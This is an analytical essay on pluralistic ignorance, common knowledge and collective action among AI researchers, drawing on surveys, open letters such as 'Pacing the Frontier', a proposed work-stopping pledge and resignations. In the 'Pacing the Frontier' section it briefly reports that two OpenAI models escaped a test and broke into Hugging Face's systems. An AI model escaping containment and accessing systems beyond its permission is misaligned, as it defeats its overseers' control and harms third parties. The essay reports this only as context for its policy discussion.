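Telling people that they misread their peers can change how they behave. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some first-year students discuss how students misread one another and others discuss how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

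Bursztyn and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they observed a choice that required people to give something up. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, and grouped them into sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could earn money by guessing how many people in their session had agreed, and about three quarters of them guessed too low.

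The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, every participant chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not heard the true number, 23% chose the app. The share was 9 percentage points higher among the men who had heard it, and the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

| Outcome | Without the correction | Increase with it |
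|---|---|---|
| Husband chose the job-matching app | 23% | 9 points |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home 3 to 5 months later | 6% | 10 points |
| Wife had interviewed for one by then | 1% | 5 points |

The effect on wives' employment was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show whether more of them ended up in work. About two thirds of the men whose misperception was corrected still took the gift card, so other things were holding them back too.

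Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether the men had given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a national online survey of about 1,500 men, support was 80% with a method that hid individual answers and 82% when they asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the misperception but found markedly different patterns on questions about the effects on the family. People can therefore misjudge their peers on one question and not on a closely related one, which is a reason to be careful about applying the result to AI.

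### When people notice half of the speakers

A small error about how many colleagues have spoken can stop a cascade. In the earlier example of 100 researchers with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person speaking brought in everyone. Now suppose that everyone notices only half of the people who speak. The researcher with a threshold of 0 still speaks, but the researcher with a threshold of 1 counts that as half a speaker and stays quiet. The cascade stops after one person, even though nobody's opinion or threshold has changed.

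Getting everyone to speak at once wouldn't solve the problem either if people can fall silent again, although in the original group everyone could have kept speaking. Here, each of the 100 would notice the equivalent of 49.5 others, so only the 50 people with thresholds of 49 or below would continue. The number of speakers would then drop to 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1.

The example is about failing to notice what colleagues do. Misjudging what they think has a similar effect, because a researcher who overestimates how many colleagues would disapprove of her will want more of them to speak up before she does.

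### What language researchers guessed in 2022

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which compared ML researchers' own opinions with their guesses about one another's (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2023). NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey.

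Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements. They then predicted what percentage of the target group would agree with each, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each band to average the predictions.

| Statement, abridged | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
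| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily use for harm | 59% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
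| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

The error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents expected about half the field to hold the view, but fewer than one in five did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most of the community thought. A few confident people can make an opinion seem common, and those who disagree may then think they are in the minority.

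On AI risk, the average predictions were almost exactly right, but individuals were often far off. According to the longer 2022 version of the paper, the average error ranged from 18.5 percentage points in the most accurate group of respondents to 20.9 points in the least accurate, those who had called themselves "completely confident". The wide bands account for part of this error, because even someone who chose the right band could be up to 10 points off.

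Unsure people also tend to guess near the middle. The average predictions for all 32 statements lay between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. A statement that divided the field, such as the one about artificial general intelligence, would therefore get a fairly accurate prediction even from people who knew little. This explanation works less well for the statement about catastrophe, because its average prediction of 37% was close to the lowest for any statement. Respondents evidently sensed that this was a minority view. Still, nine statements had average predictions between 35% and 38%, and actual agreement with them ranged from 30% to 51%, so it was partly luck that the prediction about catastrophe came within one point.

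These results look much more like ordinary disagreement, with a good deal of ignorance about individual colleagues, than like pluralistic ignorance. There was no silent majority that thought catastrophe plausible, and the majority who wanted to prioritise artificial general intelligence were not hidden. Announcing the true figures in the summer of 2022 would have made people who had guessed too low feel less alone and people who had guessed too high feel more alone. This evidence does not clearly show that hidden agreement about AI risk kept language researchers quiet in 2022.

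Regulation is a partial exception. Respondents' average prediction was only 6 points too low, but 31% of them thought that at most a fifth of their colleagues wanted any regulation, when 41% did. A researcher among that 31% who favoured regulation would have seen a good reason to keep quiet about it.

### How far the result reaches

The survey covers one subfield, and 73% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 22% in industry. People living in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the field's main professional association, while people in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. About three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss research, and more than a third had heard about the survey there. Twitter users may be better than other researchers at guessing what other Twitter users think.

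The low response rate matters for both the errors and the accurate guesses. Respondents predicted the opinions of the whole target group, but Michael and colleagues could compare those predictions only with the 5% who answered. If the other 95% were keener on scaling, the predictions were more accurate than they seem. The 2022 version has a partial check on another statement, about neighbouring sciences. Researchers in industry were less enthusiastic than academics, but 68% of them still agreed with it, well above the 53% that respondents had predicted for the field.

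An average can also hide the guesses of the people who matter most for a cascade. Suppose the 36% who thought catastrophe plausible had guessed that only 20% of the field agreed with them, and everyone else had guessed about 47%. The overall average would still be 37%, but the worried researchers would have felt far more isolated than they were. This probably didn't happen, since people more often overestimate how many others share their views, but the published averages don't rule it out.

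The survey also asked mainly about opinions, not about what researchers ought to do. Language researchers could have known how many colleagues feared a catastrophe and still misjudged how many would respect someone for saying so in public. The statement about releasing easily misused systems comes closest to measuring a norm, and the average guess for it was within two points of the actual figure.

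The survey closed five months before ChatGPT was released. Many researchers have since argued about AI risk in public, which could have made guesses about colleagues' opinions more accurate. But if the loudest people on either side are unrepresentative, these arguments could also have distorted the guesses, as the debate about scaling apparently did. Nobody appears to have published comparable data on researchers' opinions about severe risks and their predictions of colleagues' opinions since 2022, or any such data for the technical staff of a frontier company.

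In another national survey of Saudi men, Bursztyn and colleagues found that those who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives made very small errors in judging other men's opinions, while those who rarely discussed it made very large ones. By analogy, engineers who often discuss risk at work should judge their own colleagues' views fairly well. They may be much worse at judging the views of their counterparts at a rival firm, with whom they can't discuss confidential work. Misjudging rivals does more damage to the restraint norm, because a company that might slow down cares about what its rivals would do.

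### Social scientists and open science

Researchers in other fields do misjudge one another about norms of good practice. Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, surveyed economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists in 2018 and 2020. They paid published authors $75 or $100 to take part in the first round. Of all the authors and doctoral students they contacted, 53% responded at least once, a far higher rate than any of the large surveys about AI has achieved.

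Ferguson and colleagues asked researchers about posting data or code online and about pre-registration, which means recording hypotheses or planned analyses before a study. Support was 88% for posting and 58% for pre-registration. When respondents estimated opinion across their discipline, on average they underestimated support for both practices, particularly pre-registration. They also underestimated how many colleagues had ever done either. Part of the gap may come from the sample, since Ferguson and colleagues recruited from leading journals and departments but asked about whole disciplines.

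The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes these practices, found a similar gap in its own survey. White reports that over 75% of respondents supported publishing null results (studies that find no effect), but fewer than half thought their colleagues did. Researchers who perceived more support for a practice also followed it more often, even after controlling for their own opinion of it. Bicchieri's theory would predict this, although people who already share their data may simply have more colleagues who do the same.

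Enthusiasts for open science are more likely to answer surveys about it, which could inflate the support they find. Thomas, Bourg and Saxe (2025), in *Beliefs about social dynamics and open science*, avoided this problem by handing out a survey at regular laboratory meetings, where 95% of those present took it. Attitudes were still very positive. Respondents also gave different motives for their own sharing than for other people's, so they may have misread colleagues' reasons even where they could see what those colleagues did.

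Open science spread even though researchers misjudged what their colleagues thought of it. Among social scientists who had their doctorates by 2009, the share who had ever used one of the practices rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% in 2020, by their own recollection. Perceptions seem to have lagged behind a change that was already under way. But posting data takes little effort and doesn't require anyone else to do it, so a researcher can start without knowing what her colleagues think. The same is true of following the disclosure norm. Speaking out about severe risks or holding back work leaves a researcher more exposed, so a mistaken belief about colleagues is more likely to prevent it.

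### The missing question

A survey could test whether pluralistic ignorance now holds back the speaking norm by asking researchers whether they agree that "a researcher who believes AI poses severe risks should say so publicly", and what percentage of their colleagues they think would agree. It would need to define "colleagues" to fit each person's reference network, such as authors at the same conference or technical staff at the same company, and should report each company separately. Small payments for accurate predictions would discourage careless guesses. The survey could also ask whether respondents would think less of a colleague who spoke out, and how many others they expect would.

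If 70% agreed and the typical guess was 35%, that would be strong evidence of pluralistic ignorance, especially if the worried respondents guessed as low as everyone else. The survey team could then copy the Saudi experiment by telling a random half of respondents the true figure and inviting everyone to sign a public statement. If 35% agreed and the typical guess was also 35%, the field would really be divided, and publicizing colleagues' opinions would have little effect.

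A third possibility is that 70% of researchers agree, most researchers correctly guess that figure, and the worried ones still say nothing. They would then be held back by the personal consequences of speaking, or by the lack of a signal to speak together, which an open letter can sometimes provide.

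## Open letters and common knowledge

Suppose three engineers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, would each warn the public about a model if the other two did so at the same time. A friend asks them separately, hears yes from all three, and privately tells each one that the other two have agreed. Everyone now knows that everyone is willing, but Ana may still hesitate because she doesn't know whether Ben has heard about Chloe. If he hasn't, he may expect Chloe to stay silent and do the same, leaving Ana to speak without him. Ben and Chloe can have the same worry. If the three publish their names on one page, the worry goes away, because each knows that the others can see the same names.

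In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe defines something as common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume was perhaps the first to refer explicitly, in 1740, to the role of mutual knowledge in coordination. People don't have to work through the endless layers in their heads. In Chwe's example, two colleagues on a crowded bus hear a friend on the pavement invite them for a drink. If they catch each other's eye, they both know they can get off together. When a party invitation is emailed by blind copy, the recipients learn about the party, but they can see who else has been told only if the list of recipients is open.

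Some experimental evidence suggests that publicity matters in this way. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, a post published by Farrell (2015), Chwe describes a study by Eric Arias in a Mexican village, where residents heard an audio soap opera against domestic violence. It had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who listened at home on a CD, but it did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. Hills blocked the loudspeaker in part of the village, so the comparison depends partly on where people lived.

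Correcting a mistaken belief about colleagues can be enough when each person acts separately. The Saudi husbands who learned their neighbours' true opinions could sign their wives up for the job-matching app without waiting for anyone else. Ana needs more because her choice depends on what two other people do on the same day.

Common knowledge also has no effect on people who would hold back even if everyone else acted. Chwe separates coordination problems, in which each person wants to act if enough others do, from free-rider problems, in which each person prefers to let others act. Speaking out is mostly a coordination problem, since it is safer when others do it too. Slowing down is partly a free-rider problem. Chwe adds that punishing free riders is itself a coordination problem, because people usually want to join in only if others do.

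### Restarting a stalled group

In the altered group of 100 researchers described earlier, only the first person speaks out, because nobody has a threshold of 1 and two people have a threshold of 2.

Suppose an organiser collects signatures in confidence and promises to publish nothing until she has a certain number. If she sets the number at three, a researcher who is willing to go public only with at least two others can sign safely, because no name will be published with fewer than two others.

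| Names needed for release | Researchers willing to sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing comes out |
| 3 | 3 | The letter comes out and the other 97 join one by one |
| 50 | 50 | The letter comes out and the other 50 join one by one |
| 100 | 100 | The letter comes out, unless a single person refuses |

A release point of 3 restarts adoption without changing anybody's opinion or threshold. The organiser doesn't know the thresholds and may set the number too low. But a failed attempt does little damage as long as the names stay secret, so secrecy before release matters as much as publicity afterwards. Chwe describes Callisto, a reporting system for sexual assault that uses the same idea. A survivor can deposit evidence that goes to the authorities only if somebody else reports the same perpetrator, so nobody has to be the sole accuser.

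A published list also helps when people notice only half of the colleagues who speak, because everyone can count the same names. But it can't create support that doesn't exist. In the group where 30% will speak regardless, 30% never will, and the rest have evenly spread thresholds, exactly half will sign if the organiser requires signatures from half the group. If she requires 60%, only 54% will sign, so the letter won't be published.

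### A pledge to stop work

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applied this idea to restraint. The post appeared on LessWrong, a web forum popular with safety researchers, and suggests that many researchers may keep doing work that worries them because they feel powerless to change its direction alone. One inspiration for the post was synthetic biology, where researchers agreed to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

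Each person who signed would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier company signed too. The post leaves both numbers open. Its provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or they could come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

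The proposal begins with a survey of whether employees would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, why. If enough would, a secure website would collect real names and verify employment. It would keep the names confidential until the condition was met, but would show running totals for each company under labels such as "Org. A". Pledgers could use the totals to judge when to get ready, and the public could see how many researchers were prepared to make a personal sacrifice.

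*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes several obstacles. No known method can confirm a work email address without some risk that the employer will find out. People who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff of Chinese companies might face worse consequences. The author was not in a position to run the project and offered it to anyone able to take it on.

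Requiring every company to take part keeps rivals from overtaking the pledgers during the halt. One reader pointed out that a year's pause would need people from xAI, because the companies he trusted least were only a few months behind. But the requirement also lets the least willing workforce block the halt. If N were 50, then 400 pledges at one company and 300 at another would achieve nothing while a third had 49.

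A deeper difference between this pledge and a letter is that the pledge's signatories can still back out after their names are published. A letter's signatories have already spoken when it comes out, but when the pledge takes effect, everyone is still at work and must decide whether to leave. Someone who wanted the race to slow but preferred to keep her salary could stay and hope that enough others would leave. Published names would make this embarrassing, which might hold some people to their word, but the design solves the problem of going first much better than it solves free-riding.

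### Eight letters

The letters that researchers have actually signed mostly ask for less. The table compares the main ones since 2015. The Future of Life Institute was responsible for those of 2015, 2017, March 2023 and October 2025.

| Letter | Request | Signatories | Leaders of frontier companies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Over 8,000 | DeepMind's founders | Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research within days |
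| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Agreement with 23 principles, one of them against cutting corners on safety | Over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers, and several thousand others | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI | California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000 | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | No frontier company announced a pause |
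| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Over 350 at release | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain announced an AI safety summit about a week later |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | 13 | None | California later protected whistleblowers by law |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Tens of thousands | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | No government adopted the prohibition |
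| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse two military uses of their models | Nearly 1,000 staff | It was addressed to them | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI development | Over 1,200 staff | Head of Anthropic, chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

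The last column records what came next, which may have had other causes. For instance, Britain was already talking to AI companies before the extinction statement. Signature totals are also hard to compare, because anyone could sign the pause letter and its organisers didn't check names at first, so some signatures were forged.

The two staff letters, from 2024 and February 2026, are closer to the speaking norm than the rest because the signatories were speaking to or about their own employers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind had signed the "right to warn" letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk, so they were asking for permission to follow the speaking norm. Six of the thirteen withheld their names.

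The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, the signatories urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. People with no ties to any AI company organised the letter and verified that every signatory worked at Google or OpenAI.

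The letter's text comes close to describing common knowledge. The signatories accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (reproduced in Reece, 2026). Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 names on the public list on 27 February. Engadget counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at nearly a thousand. This growth fits a cascade, but it would look much the same if people had heard about the letter on different days.

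### Do milder requests draw more senior names?

Two open letters about AI from the spring of 2023 suggest that a letter need not be mild to attract important signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the March letter calling for a six-month pause. About ten weeks later, all three signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI.

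The May statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it required nothing in particular of anyone. So company leaders seem to care more about how much a letter asks of them than about how alarming its wording is. The rest of the table mostly fits this pattern. Leaders signed the 2015 and 2017 letters, which asked for research and good principles, but did not sign the proposed prohibition of 2025.

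The evidence supports only the claim that demanding requests put off the people who would have to carry them out. The claim does not extend to academics, who are asking other people to stop when they call for a halt to frontier training. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed the pause letter as well as the extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, signed the call for a prohibition.

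Even that rests on eight letters, which are not independent of one another. The organisers wrote them for different audiences and may have asked different people to sign. Opinion also moved quickly in 2023. Between the March and May letters, Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, which may have made it easier for others to sign.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

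The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. The signatories report that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may therefore need the option to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

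The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

The senior signatories came from fierce rivals. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, along with Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman and Hassabis were not named at the head of the list, although both had signed the extinction statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace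 the Frontier*, noted the absence of xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request as companies. OpenAI said AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic linked its support to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves.

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 by the next day, so over nine tenths of those names were on the list within hours of the announcement. This suggests the organisers had gathered many of them beforehand, as in the example of the letter that is published only once it has enough support. By contrast, "We Will Not Be Divided" gathered most of its names in public.

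John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The word "possible" is apt, because the comments signatories left on the site show that they agree on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity won't survive unless the companies coordinate to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and perhaps more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. An engineer reading the list learns that hundreds of her peers want the option to slow down, but she can't tell how many would use it.

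### Ten percent of Anthropic?

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated what share of each company had signed by the evening of 28 July.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who signed | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Signatures | 546 | 350 | 199 |
| Employees on LinkedIn | 5,567 | 10,473 | 10,219 |

LinkedIn is an unreliable record of who works at a company, because people forget to update their profiles when they leave, some never make one, and anybody can claim to work anywhere. The signature counts are also unreliable, because Trask got them by searching the web page for each company's name, and some entries contain the name twice, such as that of a research engineer at "Google DeepMind, Google".

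Google's figure has a worse problem because its numerator and denominator count different groups. The signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer who works with Google Cloud's media and entertainment customers, but the denominator of about 10,000 is far too small to be all of Google. The true share for Google DeepMind is probably below 1.9%.

None of the three percentages describes technical staff alone, the group that matters most for safety norms. Anthropic's signatories include a recruiter and a public-sector account executive, and its LinkedIn total presumably includes many people in similar jobs. If half of the company's employees do technical work and technical staff gave 80% of the signatures, then nearly 16% of technical staff signed. With other assumptions, the figure could be lower than 9.8%. The ranking of the companies is more reliable, because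 only very large errors would put OpenAI above Anthropic.

The percentages also count only people who signed, and many who agreed may not have. Some would have been on holiday or unaware of the letter, and others dislike petitions. Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed, and thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. The percentages are therefore a minimum for agreement with the request. They are little help in estimating how many staff are committed enough to persuade others.

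Of the 1,134 people on the list that first day, 267 (24%) were anonymous. That is a lot for a mild request that several of the companies' leaders had signed and two companies had supported. Some of the 267 may have feared a manager or a future employer. Others may have wanted to avoid strangers on the internet, or may never sign anything publicly. Anonymity seems to fall when leaders approve. When Engadget counted, about half of the people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" while their employers were negotiating with the Pentagon had withheld their names. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes an earlier letter, about the harms of Amazon's AI, whose signatories were all anonymous. But the three letters also differ in subject and workforce, so approval may not be the reason.

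An anonymous signature adds one to the total but does little else for common knowledge. If an engineer will speak up only after two people on her team have, she can't tell from "Anonymous, OpenAI" whether either of them signed. People sign anonymously so that their managers can't tell either.

### Cheap talk, marketing and soft wording

One complaint about *Pacing the Frontier* is that signing it required almost no sacrifice. The signatories asked a government to act and promised nothing about their own work. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on management, as happened in November 2023 after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The reader compared the July letter to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons, which had little influence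 on policy. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed. He wrote that officials know they don't know what is important, and that a credible public signal helps them justify doing more.

Staff pressure on management has a mixed record. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, recalls that staff objections contributed to Google's decision in 2018 not to renew Project Maven, its work on drone surveillance images for the US military. The February 2026 letter put the same kind of pressure on OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. This time OpenAI's employees did not threaten to leave, as they had in 2023.

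Statements that are easy to make can still be informative, depending on what the speaker would gain by lying. Someone who wants others to join her before she speaks up has no reason to feign willingness, since she would only mislead the people who joined her. A company that hopes to race ahead while others slow down has good reason to praise restraint. The objection that signing a letter is easy is therefore weak against letters that support the norm of speaking up and strong against those that support restraint.

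A second complaint is that AI companies may profit from safety warnings. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. In June 2026, days after filing to go public, the company suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Rules that suit large companies might also keep smaller ones out.

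The surveys of academic authors described earlier are good evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear, but they don't show why a particular executive signed a particular letter. Joint marketing by staff of four rivals would be odd, but all four companies could gain from rules that burden newcomers. Even unjustified suspicion weakens a letter. If an engineer believes her chief executive signed to please investors, she can't tell from his signature what he really thinks, or how he would treat her if she spoke more bluntly than he did.

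Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, critiqued the statement clause by clause and found it too soft. By his account, experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and the signatories had reduced this to saying that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argued that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. He disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it assumes that the technology is good but needs some care. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Even so, he was glad the statement existed and especially welcomed its candour about automated research.

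Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He thought the organisers had made about the best available trade-off between how much the letter said and who would sign it. The vagueness was deliberate, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now can all support preparing to do so.

The vague wording has a drawback that neither of them mentions. Chwe points out that common knowledge requires people to know how others understand a message, as well as knowing that others received it. Soares suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the escape of OpenAI's models, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. If the signatories also read the phrase differently from one another, a researcher who fears extinction can't learn from the list how many of the others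 share that fear. The 2023 statement had far fewer signatories but made this clearer because it mentioned extinction explicitly.

Letters can also spread opposing norms. In the same week, Nvidia's chief executive led a letter against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier company to decline to sign.

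### Blaming a company by name

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026 by a coalition of academics, campaigners and technology founders, accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

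The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and the contact addresses on the statement's site are the Center's. The Future of Life Institute publicised the accusation the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026).

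The letter was an attempt at a sanction, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a loss of reputation could have been expensive. The signatories also treated the weakening of the pledges as blameworthy, as one would expect if a norm of keeping such pledges existed.

Whether it shows a norm among ML researchers depends on who did the blaming. Several signatories are well-known AI researchers, including Judea Pearl, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey. But many are mathematicians, philosophers, lawyers or novelists, and none of those on the site lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Bicchieri would expect an engineer at Anthropic to care most about her own team and her counterparts at rival firms. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who criticised xAI over Grok 4, belonged to that smaller circle, though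 he was only one person.

The signatories also don't agree on a rule for engineers to follow. They include Soares and the leaders of PauseAI, a campaign to halt frontier development, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who helped found a movement to accelerate it. Someone who wants faster progress can sign because of the line about regulation, and someone who wants a halt can sign because of the line about racing. They agree that Anthropic has behaved badly, but an engineer who wanted to avoid their disapproval would not know whether to slow down or to stop asking for regulation.

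A sanction like this may also encourage companies to promise less, since a company that never made a safety pledge can't break one. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and single out Anthropic because it claims to be different. The counterargument is that a reputation for safety attracts recruits and customers, and a company that hasn't earned that reputation should lose those benefits. Otherwise companies would benefit from their promises whether or not they kept them. Campaigners could address both concerns by comparing all companies on the same conduct, including those that had promised nothing.

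### After signing

Public promises have sometimes changed people's behaviour. In his 2015 post, Chwe summarises work by the political scientist Gerry Mackie on footbinding in China. A family that left its daughter's feet unbound risked being unable to find her a husband. Reformers formed societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom, which had lasted over a thousand years, collapsed within a generation.

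Those families made promises about their own conduct, their neighbours could see whether they kept them, and the promise about sons removed the main reason for binding daughters' feet. Letters about AI rarely have any of these features. Most of the signatories in the table asked somebody else to act, so they had no promise to keep.

Signatories' later conduct suggests that signing commits people to very little. Elon Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The three chief executives who signed the extinction statement went on training larger models. Five months after defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop training, Kaplan signed a call for a way to slow everyone at once. He was consistent, though, in holding both times that restraint should depend on what other companies do.

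Some employees have done more than sign open letters. In March 2026, more than 30 staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic against the government in a court brief. Even if all of them had also signed "We Will Not Be Divided", they would make up only about one in thirty of its signatories. Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee and resigned two months later with a public warning.

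It is hard to tell whether signing influenced these decisions, because people who are ready to take a risk are also more likely to sign. Organisers could test this by inviting a random half of a company's eligible staff to sign, then comparing the two halves a few months later, before inviting the rest. If the invited half had raised more concerns or turned down more projects, that would show the letter had changed what people did.

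## Resignations and public changes of mind

An engineer risks little by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed, so her signature is weak evidence of how worried she is. Resigning can mean giving up a career and a fortune. Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that requires a sacrifice and reveals something about the person who performs it. The signal works when people who hold a belief are much more likely to perform the act than people who don't, and the sacrifice helps by deterring those who don't.

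Suppose an observer thinks that 30% of the engineers at an AI company are truly alarmed. If 60% of the alarmed engineers and 30% of the others would sign a mild letter, an engineer who signs has a 46% chance of being alarmed. Now suppose that 5% of the alarmed engineers would resign, give up a large sum and say why, but only 0.1% of the others would. An engineer who resigns this way has a 96% chance of being alarmed. Resignation is stronger evidence of alarm, even though few alarmed engineers resign, because almost none of the others would give up the money.

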